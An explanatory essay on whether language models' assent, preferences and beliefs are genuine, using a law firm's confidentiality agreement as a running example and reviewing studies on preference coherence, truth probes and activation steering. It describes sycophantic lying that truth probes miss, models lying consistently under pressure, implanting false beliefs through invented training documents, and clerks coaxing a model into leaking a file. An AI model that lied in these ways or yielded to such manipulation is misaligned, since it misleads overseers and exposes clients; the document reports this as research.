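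A formula may also fail to yield when it should. The firm could test for this by continuing the saved conversation in two ways, many times each. In one, the client's signed release for the Harlow file arrives through the channel the firm uses for such things. In the other, a clerk sends a message of the same length and tone saying that the release is surely on its way. The firm can then calculate

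P(discloses | release) − P(discloses | clerk's message).

A model that discloses the file 90% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second scores 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86. A model that discloses it in response to almost any request might score 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and one that never discloses anything scores 0. The firm may well prefer the last model because it keeps every secret, but its refusals would be weak evidence that it understood the terms, since it kept refusing after they had expired.

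The firm should run these comparisons during real work, such as drafting letters after a long exchange, and with whatever personality it plans to give the assistant. It should also keep the terms in the model's context. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* reports that, in a guessing game much like Tufino's, models kept to their secret target more reliably when it was written into the context. So a model that has written "I won't disclose any file labelled confidential" has a specific commitment to be consistent with, whereas "Sure, I'll be careful" leaves the details to be settled each time someone asks.

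Finally, the firm could delete the request for agreement and the model's yes from some copies of the conversation, then send every copy the same messages. If the model gives up files 4% of the time whether or not the agreement is there, its discretion probably comes from a general habit of caution about labelled files. The model would be reliable, but that would be no evidence that its yes had committed it to anything. If it gives up files 30% of the time without the agreement and 4% with it, then agreeing changed what the model did later.

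## Do models' preferences cohere, and do they act on them?

Someone who accepts terms prefers accepting them to the alternative, at least for the moment. If the law firm's model has preferences, they should show up in choices beyond a single yes. Researchers therefore test whether a model's many choices are consistent with one another, and whether it acts on them when its answers have consequences. Recent models do well on the simplest tests of consistency and less well on stricter ones. There is also little evidence that they work harder for outcomes they say they prefer.

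### Turning choices into utilities

Most of these studies use forced choices. A researcher shows the language model two options, makes it pick one, and repeats this for many pairs, varying the order to offset any habit of picking the first option. The researcher then fits a utility model, which gives each option a number called its utility. The bigger the gap between two utilities, the more reliably the language model should pick the option with the higher one. In a common version, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability of choosing option i over option j is

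P(i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(uⱼ − uᵢ)),

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two utilities. Fitting means adjusting the utilities until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

Suppose the firm's model picks drafting letters over proofreading 73% of the time, and proofreading over sorting invoices 62% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 (73 to 27) for the first choice and about 1.6 (62 to 38) for the second. Under this formula the odds multiply, so the model should pick letters over invoices with odds of about 4.4, or 82% of the time. One set of utilities fits all three pairs if the model does roughly that, but no set fits if it picks invoices over letters 60% of the time. Researchers therefore often leave some choices out of the fitting and check whether the utilities predict them.

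In the second case, the model's preferences also form a cycle: letters over proofreading, proofreading over invoices, and invoices over letters. A cycle violates transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, mention the standard reason this matters. Someone with cyclic preferences will pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C, which leaves them with what they started with and less money. But a few transitive choices are weak evidence of transitive preferences. Someone who decided all three comparisons by coin toss would avoid a cycle three times out of four, because only two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

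In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. According to the summary in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), the models' choices were transitive, stable when repeated and well described by a utility function, and larger and more capable models were more coherent. These were stated preferences, since nothing followed from the models' answers.

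Ajayi and colleagues also cite a philosophical complaint that utility functions are easy to ascribe. A program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet would make perfectly transitive choices, and anyone could fit utilities that predicted all its future choices. But it wouldn't prefer apples to pears in any sense that would interest the firm. We could expose this by rewording an option, or by making one much better without changing its first letter. A good fit therefore shows that something orders the options, but we need further tests to learn whether it is a preference about what the options describe.

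### A steady order with unsteady strength

Buchanan and Foster ran tests of this kind on twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk, and replied with a single letter. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Transitivity was also high. Four models scored a perfect 1, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. All twelve were averse to risk, though some much more than others.

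The models did less well when the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter. In one test, options A and B were the same portfolio, so a model with no bias would split its choices evenly and score 1, while a model that always gave the same letter would score 0. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with 0.836. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000. The bias was harmless in this test because the portfolios were identical, but it matters for the other results. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before they scored transitivity, so the high transitivity scores describe preferences with that bias removed.

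Another test added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both of the others, so it should not have changed the odds between the original two. The models' average scores, where 1 again means no change, ran from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.122 on a single comparison means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15. A change of that size can reverse a model's choice if it favoured A over B by 2 to 1, but leaves A well ahead if it favoured A by 1,000 to 1.

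These models mostly keep the same order of preference, but the strength of their preferences depends partly on how the question is presented. This is a risk for the firm when a decision is close. If a model has nearly equal preferences for withholding a file and sending it to one colleague, a clerk might get it to send the file to the colleague by adding, "or we could just post it online".

### Climbing a ladder

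The test in *Incoherent Values?* is based on the principle that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a seven-step ladder, with three weaker versions below the original and three stronger ones above. People then reviewed the ladders, and a series of checks using GPT-5.5 removed any whose order was doubtful, leaving 100 of 146. An invented ladder about a village's medical care might start with a nurse who visits once a year, have a small clinic at step 4, and end with a fully staffed hospital.

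Each step then competed against 30 fixed statements about other things, 20 times each. This gives a curve of seven win rates for every ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next, a property called monotonicity. For example:

- 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 passes;
- 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 fails.

The second curve fails because the model chose the clinic in 10 of 20 trials at step 4 but chose the better clinic at step 5 in only 9. The test is strict, so Ajayi and colleagues also counted the curves that showed a statistically clear trend across the seven steps, with or without dips. The table gives both percentages for some of the models, with reasoning off and on.

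| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the higher one at least 99% of the time, so misunderstanding the ladders can't explain the failures. It chose the better clinic over the worse one, but sometimes chose the better clinic less often than the worse one when each was compared with something else.

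Coherence also didn't rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed on 60.0% of curves. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it. Results with reasoning on also varied by subject, with models passing on an average of 89% of curves about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would explain why the failures cluster on contested subjects.

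One weakness of the test is that a flat curve passes, because it never falls. A model that preferred the comparison statement whatever the village received would pass every time. That preference could be reasonable if the comparison mattered far more than any clinic, but passing would not show whether the model's preferences respond to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate of the sixteen configurations tested but also the fewest curves with a clear trend, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from flatter curves.

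### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's stated preferences may differ from its revealed preferences, which are the ones it shows when it has to carry out what it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested the revealed preferences of twenty models from ten providers. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply, then answered the question or started the task it had chosen.

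In one experiment the models chose between different kinds of questions, most of them taken from Quora. They liked explaining concepts and avoided recommending products or making ethical judgements. Nearly all of them liked what the researchers call "leisure" questions best. The researchers had let models write whatever they wanted, then composed these questions to prompt similar writing. In another experiment the models chose between professional tasks and tended to favour scientific and technical work over real estate.

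More capable models had cycles less often. On the questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general ability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67. The ladder results seem to conflict with this because the two tests measure different things. If a model's win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.85 between two steps of a ladder, the curve fails, but there is no cycle because the model still prefers both steps to the comparison statement. A cycle requires the win rate to fall from above one half to below it. A ladder also gives the model six chances to slip. If slips were independent, a model with a 9% chance of slipping at each step would pass on about 57% of curves, close to GPT-5.4's score with reasoning.

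Ladders also put small improvements next to each other, whereas Wang and colleagues compared questions from different categories, where preferences were often strong. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories typically implied that it would choose the favourite 97% of the time. Cycles are easier to avoid when options are so far apart. A model can therefore have a reliable broad order of preference and still choose erratically between options that differ only slightly.

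Position bias complicates the trend. A model that mostly picks whichever option comes first will produce cycles, because its choices have little to do with the options. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation on the questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60, though the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, leaving out seven such models weakened it to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, since choices that follow position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair for describing behaviour, but if capable models have fewer cycles mainly because they attend to both options, the trend is weak evidence that they have more consistent values.

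It is also debatable how much it adds to make the model do the task it chose. Economists pay people according to their choices to give them a reason to choose what they really want. Here the only stake is the task itself, so a model has a reason to choose carefully only if it matters to the model which task it does. The experiments on tedium come closest to testing whether it does. Models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this gap was wider in more capable models. Among models that always reason first, the more capable ones also chose the longer version of creative tasks more often, which they would have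 had no reason to do if they were only trying to write less.

Anthropic reports similar measurements in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos describe revealed preferences between tasks along five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. The cards cover only Claude models, so they can't show whether other developers' models have the same preferences.

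Wang and colleagues found that all twenty models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The experiments didn't include requests for agreement, but "No, I can't promise that" is an unwelcome answer too. If the same tendency operates when the firm presents its terms, the model's yes might come from a real and stable preference for avoiding a refusal. That answer would then be poor evidence that the model is willing to keep the files secret.

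### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model will act on a preference, that preference should affect its behavior outside the questions used to reveal it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect the quality of models' work. They first had seven models choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never less than 88.9%, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

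The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The instructions said that a sponsor would fund a particular cause if the model's entry won a competition. The cause came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the instructions and from the bottom third in another. A panel of three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the causes. Zhou and Ackerman compared other changes to the instructions in the same way.

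| Instructions for the first piece | Instructions for the second piece | Judges preferred the first piece |
|---|---|---|
| A cause the model ranked high | A cause the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make an effort | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance, and its margin of error (48.7% to 53.6%) allows only a small effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Bigger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives led to no better work than instructions that named no cause. The models could do better, since the appeal for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

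Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found in forced choices should not be taken as evidence of what motivates a model. They have good evidence for this in the models and tasks they tested. But it is less clear that a model lacks a preference just because the preference doesn't motivate it. A conscientious translator who cares more about pandas than about tax policy would translate equally well for either cause, because that preference shouldn't affect the quality of a translation. The appeal for effort may not have motivated the models either. It made their essays and reports longer and their vocabulary rarer, which would be expected if they read it as a description of the writing required. The models also may not have treated the sponsor as real, although their worse work for harmful causes suggests that they took some account of what the prize was.

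Zhou and Ackerman cite some evidence that preferences affect other behaviour. Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model keeps a confidentiality agreement mostly by refusing requests, so the lack of a clear effect on performance is less worrying for the firm than it first appears.

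### The same preference in another format

A preference should also hold when someone asks about it in a different way. The previous experiments mostly used one format each, so a model could answer coherently in one format without applying the same values in others. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared two formats in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, then asked for amounts of money.

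Suppose we ask a model the most a traveller would pay for a room, and its answers are $300 with a sea view and $220 without. We then tell it that both rooms cost $200 and ask how much more the room with the view could cost before the traveller stopped preferring it. The answer should be $80. If its answer is $30, no single set of values fits all three answers.

The researchers asked every question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. Depending on the model, answers in the two formats disagreed by more than chance could easily explain in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons. In 2.1% to 12.5%, the model reliably favoured one option in one format and the opposite option in the other. The typical error left after fitting the best possible set of values was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

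These figures describe what the models said about someone else's wishes, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences. Ford and colleagues also didn't ask people the same questions, and people's answers about what they would pay are known to depend on the wording. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that coherence in one format carries over to another. The firm's model might consistently rank protecting a client above finishing a letter on time but, when asked how long a delay would justify a disclosure, name one so short that the ranking seems to mean very little.

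### Whether goals explain the behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein propose a more general test in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. The main question for a language model is then whether its outputs are stable enough that the best explanation of them is that they promote goals.

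This requires more than transitive choices. The alphabetical program has a perfectly stable order, but it does nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A system with a goal uses different means in different circumstances, and looks for another way when one is blocked. Goldstein and Levinstein find such behaviour in coding agents, which are language models that plan, write and test software over many steps and change their approach when something fails. But they also see three complications: the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and what appears to be a goal may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training.

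They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because small changes in a prompt can alter what a model seems to be aiming at. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might produce a different agent with its own goals, which is much like Chalmers's view of conversations. Or the instability might be superficial, with a single goal, such as pleasing the user, behind all the varied outputs.

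The second reply would preserve the idea that the model has goals, but not that its assent is sincere. If the model says yes to please whoever is asking, it has a stable goal, but the wrong one for the firm, because it could also say yes to please a clerk who wants a file. The evidence for such a goal is mixed. It fits the models' reluctance to give unwelcome answers, but not their preference for "leisure" questions over the ones people actually ask, or their avoidance of tedious work that users often want done. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have goals of their own, and call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is across different prompts.

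### What the choice costs

Forced choices are easy to explain without a preference because the model gives up so little by choosing one option over the other. A choice is harder to explain that way if the model has to give up something it otherwise pursues. It is uncertain what counts as a sacrifice for a language model, but developers train assistants to complete users' tasks, and most assistants do so when they can. Leaving a task unfinished, or taking a much longer route to finish it, is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a sacrifice.

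The firm could ask its model to write a letter that would be quick to finish if it copied a client's bank details from a labelled file. The alternative is a slower route that reveals nothing, such as requesting the client's consent, which the firm could make 2, 10 or 50 steps long. As in the earlier comparison, it would run each version with and without the agreement in the conversation. Suppose the model took the slower route this often:

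| Extra steps needed | With the agreement | Without the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 50 | 40% | 5% |

If the firm tested only the version in which the agreement was easiest to keep, it would conclude that the agreement made almost no difference. The harder versions show that it did make a difference, and roughly where it stops being enough. The result would count against the idea that the model's only preference is to please whoever it is talking to, because the clerk would rather have the letter now.

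The firm should then block the slower route and see what the model does instead. The model might leave a blank for the bank details, offer a version of the letter that doesn't need them, or tell the clerk why it can't finish. If it does each of these when the situation calls for it, an aim of protecting the client's file explains its behaviour better than any phrase it has learned to repeat.

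## Do models' internal representations match what they say?

The law firm can test its model in many situations, but not in every situation a clerk might create. If it uses an open-weight model, it can also look for the attitude in the model's internal activity. Researchers can now find patterns of activity that separate true sentences from false ones, and preferred tasks from disliked ones. It is much harder to show that such a pattern is a belief or a preference. Some of these patterns also change a lot within one conversation.

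### How a probe works

A model processes each token in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for the token, called its activations. A probe is a separate, much simpler program that receives only these numbers, not the sentence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) likens probing a model to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes a claim.

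To train a truth probe, researchers run labelled sentences through the model, such as "Paris is the capital of France" (true) and "Penguins can fly" (false), and record the activations at one layer. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where the x's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until true sentences mostly score above zero and false ones below it. The researchers then try the probe on sentences they left out of the training.

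Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. The sentence about Paris would score 5 if its activations were 3 and 1, and the sentence about penguins would score −2 if its activations were 1 and 4. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving the activations along it raises the score.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, at least for sentences like those in the test. But the model may not use that information. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife. To find out whether a model uses the direction a probe has found, researchers have to change the activations along it, which they call steering, and see whether the output changes as expected.

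### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | An example of failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is mostly right about things the model should know | It scores "Penguins can fly" as true |
| Coherence | Its scores are consistent with each other and survive rewording | It scores both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
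| Uniformity | The same probe works across subjects | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in deciding what to write | Changing the activations along the direction makes no difference to its answers |

Early probes show why no single criterion is enough. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone and got impressive results, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts in *Still no lie detector for language models*, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, while guessing would give about 50%. This happened even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

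Burns and colleagues had instead developed Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels and looks for a direction on which scores are consistent in the way beliefs should be. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. They argued that too many properties other than truth are consistent in the same way, such as being believed by most Westerners.

To illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It picks the umbrella because that will keep you dry. A researcher then shifts the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

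None of the four criteria requires a belief to last. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, but they leave the question open, partly because philosophers less widely accept requirements on how beliefs change than requirements on beliefs held at one time. A representation could therefore meet all of them when the firm's model says yes and no longer be there an hour later.

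### Truth probes in 2026

Researchers commonly report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always scores false statements above true ones has an AUROC of 0.

Negation is no longer such an obstacle for probes, provided researchers choose the right layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts did almost perfectly on similar sentences from the fourth layer onwards. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they scored close to 0 on negated versions, consistently classifying true statements as false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

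Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on a wider range of subjects, covering five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they almost entirely failed to detect what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying (AUROC about 0.55).

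In those tests, the model first answered a science question without any context. Then a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, asked the same question and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the researchers counted that as a lie. The firm has most reason to worry about this kind of insincerity, since a model might also agree to the firm's terms just to please whoever is asking.

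The low score could also mean that the model really changed its mind, since someone with a doctorate in mathematics gives it some reason to think it was wrong. In that case, its internal representations would mark the new answer as true to the same degree as one it had kept, and a truth probe couldn't tell them apart. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets together, it did separate the switched answers from the others. But that probe might have detected whether the model gave way to the user, whatever the model believed.

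They also found that the developers' later training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, makes the problem worse. Probes trained on four other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the untuned 70B model but 0.62 in the chat version. Steering gave the weakest evidence that the model uses the direction that worked across all subjects. Steering along that direction slightly reduced the model's performance, while steering along directions specific to one subject increased its confidence in correct answers.

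Coherence also seems better treated as a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) converted probe scores into probabilities and found that they seldom obeyed the rules of probability exactly, but usually needed only modest adjustments to do so. For example, if the probabilities that a file is and isn't confidential are 0.70 and 0.36, subtracting 0.03 from each makes them add up to 1. The paper treats these numbers as estimates of how far the model's internal activity supports a claim, not as direct readings of a hidden degree of belief.

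### Reading belief from the probability of yes

Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's degree of belief with the ratio given earlier, assent ÷ (assent + dissent), instead of probes. The ratio rests on what they call the Minimal Assent Connection, the idea that a model's likelihood of saying yes to "Is it the case that p?" reflects how strongly it believes p. They exclude evasive replies from the calculation. They also exclude replies such as "I am certain that p", so that they can check separately whether a model's expressions of certainty match its degree of belief.

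The method works for any claim and doesn't require training a probe on sentences that might share some accidental feature. But a model could score high simply because it tends to agree with claims put to it. For example, the firm's model might score 0.78 for "the file is confidential" and 0.74 for "the file is not confidential". The definition permits this because Hofweber and colleagues treat consistency between a claim and its negation as a requirement of rationality, not as part of what a degree of belief is.

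They defend the requirement with an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between degrees of belief and the truth, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. If the file is confidential, the model's score is

(1 − 0.78)² + (0 − 0.74)² ≈ 0.60,

and if it isn't, the score is about 0.68. Degrees of belief of 0.52 and 0.48, which add up to 1, would score about 0.46 and 0.54. They do better whichever way the facts turn out, so a model that aimed at the truth would have no reason to keep the original pair.

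Asking the opposite question is therefore an easy way to expose a general readiness to say yes. It doesn't expose a liar, who will say yes to "Is the file confidential?" and no to "Is it public?" whatever he believes. This is why Hofweber and colleagues say that their method measures only "revealed belief". Ren and colleagues' tests of models under pressure suggest that many models can lie in this way too.

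A further test is whether a model's answers guide its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests the criterion of use this way, without looking inside the model. Suppose a model says that one patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease and another has a 25% chance, then orders a test only for the second, although the costs and benefits are the same for both. No sensible threshold for testing fits those choices, so either the model isn't acting on its stated probabilities or it is acting on them badly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared stated probabilities with behaviour in kidney disease screening, games of Werewolf (in which players have to work out who is hiding their role) and forecasts of social science experiments. It found that models' stated probabilities were relatively good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models. This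 is encouraging for claims a model has no incentive to misreport.

### Beliefs that researchers implant

Researchers rarely know what a model believed before they tested it, so some implant a belief and then test how deeply the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible (in January 2025, Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries) and others were absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance).

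They compared three methods. One put a persuasive description of the false claim in the instructions. Another edited the parts of the model associated with the fact. The third trained the model further on about 40,000 invented documents that presupposed the claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested how far each belief spread by setting tasks that didn't ask about it directly. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about kitchen safety and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Both the instructions and the invented documents produced beliefs that affected this kind of work, while editing mostly didn't.

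The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false claim over four turns. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often abandoned it, while those trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent of it. Even so, the model trained to believe the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

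Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 ordinary questions. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe generally classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, both for models trained on documents and for models that had only read instructions. The results were much the same even though the trained models' belief survived argument and the instructed models' belief didn't. So a match between a model's words and a truth probe's output can't, by itself, show that the model will keep its position.

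They also tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, implanting 20 false and 20 true claims and training probes specifically to pick out the false ones. The probes caught most of the false claims. But when the model had learned the claims from documents, the probes missed every false claim about events after its original training and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. Even when a probe picks out an implanted claim, that doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. For example, the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that.

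The firm's agreement is closer to the instructions than to the documents, because the model has read the terms in its context and nobody has retrained it. The model may well apply the terms widely and then give them up under argument. The comparison isn't exact, because the false claims contradicted things the model had already learned and the Harlow file's status probably doesn't.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

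Even a probe that works at the start of a conversation may measure something different by the end. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. After a few examples, the probe's scores reversed too. The probe had apparently been tracking the appropriate answer, which is normally the factual one.

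They trained a better probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite days, and gave the model longer conversations to read. In one, an AI system comes to claim consciousness. In another, it talks about chakras and ends by calling itself a god. At each stage they calculated a margin by adding up, over all the questions,

score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer.

If a question's factual answer scores 2 and its other answer scores −1, the question contributes their difference, 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it contributes −2, so the probe now classifies the answers backwards.

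The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative for questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on general facts was 99% with no conversation and 95% after either one, but it fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions.

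The model read these conversations as though it had written them, but Lampinen and colleagues got much the same results when they had it take part in a similar one. They also had it read an argument in which two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, and the scores moved back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a model becoming conscious.

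Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing roles rather than changing what it believed. The reversals during the argument support this conclusion, since people rarely change their beliefs at every turn. But if, as Keeling and Street would say, the attitude belongs to the character and not to the trained model, a new role may bring a new belief with it. The experiment fits both descriptions. It also covered only a few rather dramatic conversations. Because it measured activations after the model had been given an answer, it doesn't show that these activations caused any answers.

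The firm should retest a probe at the point in the conversation where it plans to use it. A probe that scored "the file is public" as false at nine o'clock might later score it as true if a conversation about office routine gradually led the assistant to take on the character of someone who thinks colleagues should share everything.

### A direction for preference

An agreement expresses an intention, and it is less obvious what a probe for an intention should look for. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to models' representations of emotions and concludes that accuracy has no equivalent, because there is no fact for an emotion to be right about. The same is true of preferences and intentions. The paper finds the best evidence for use, because changing the emotion representations systematically changes behaviour. It finds only partial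 support for coherence and no adequate evidence yet for uniformity.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did something similar for choices between tasks. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations at the end of each task's description. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks left out of training, and at 0.83 and 0.87 when entire topics were left out.

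A probe could do this by detecting whether a task is mathematics or fiction, rather than how much the model favours it. So the researchers kept the tasks the same and gave Gemma an evil character. The probe's scores for harmful tasks were on average 4.52 points lower than for harmless ones when Gemma was the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it was the evil character. The researchers also trained a probe on another program's encoding of the same text. That probe still scored the harmless tasks higher under the evil character, which suggests that the content of the conversation alone doesn't explain the reversal.

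Steering gave even clearer results on Gemma. The researchers pushed the activations for one task along the direction and those for the other task against it. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push in its favour. A random direction had no effect. This is much better evidence that a model uses a direction than anyone has for a general truth direction, but it comes from one model. The same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better.

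The characters partly shared this direction. The evil character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant still weakly predicted them (0.24). Finding a common set of aims behind all the characters would have weakened Keeling and Street's case for treating characters as having minds of their own, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one. Their results suggest instead that different characters use some of the same mechanisms to favour different things. The overlap is limited, since a probe trained on Qwen's ordinary assistant predicted almost nothing about a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic.

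### What internal evidence can settle

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models because they think behaviour provides too little evidence. They wrote in 2024 that models don't plan for the long term or act physically in the world, and can't be paid for honest answers, but that researchers can inspect and alter every activation. Their point about planning and action has weakened now that models write software and send emails over many steps, which gives researchers much more behaviour to observe.

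Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to identify attitudes unless researchers also study how models behave in many settings. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for the purposes of action. Both states can guide output, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent, but belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because nothing was at stake in any of the sentences.

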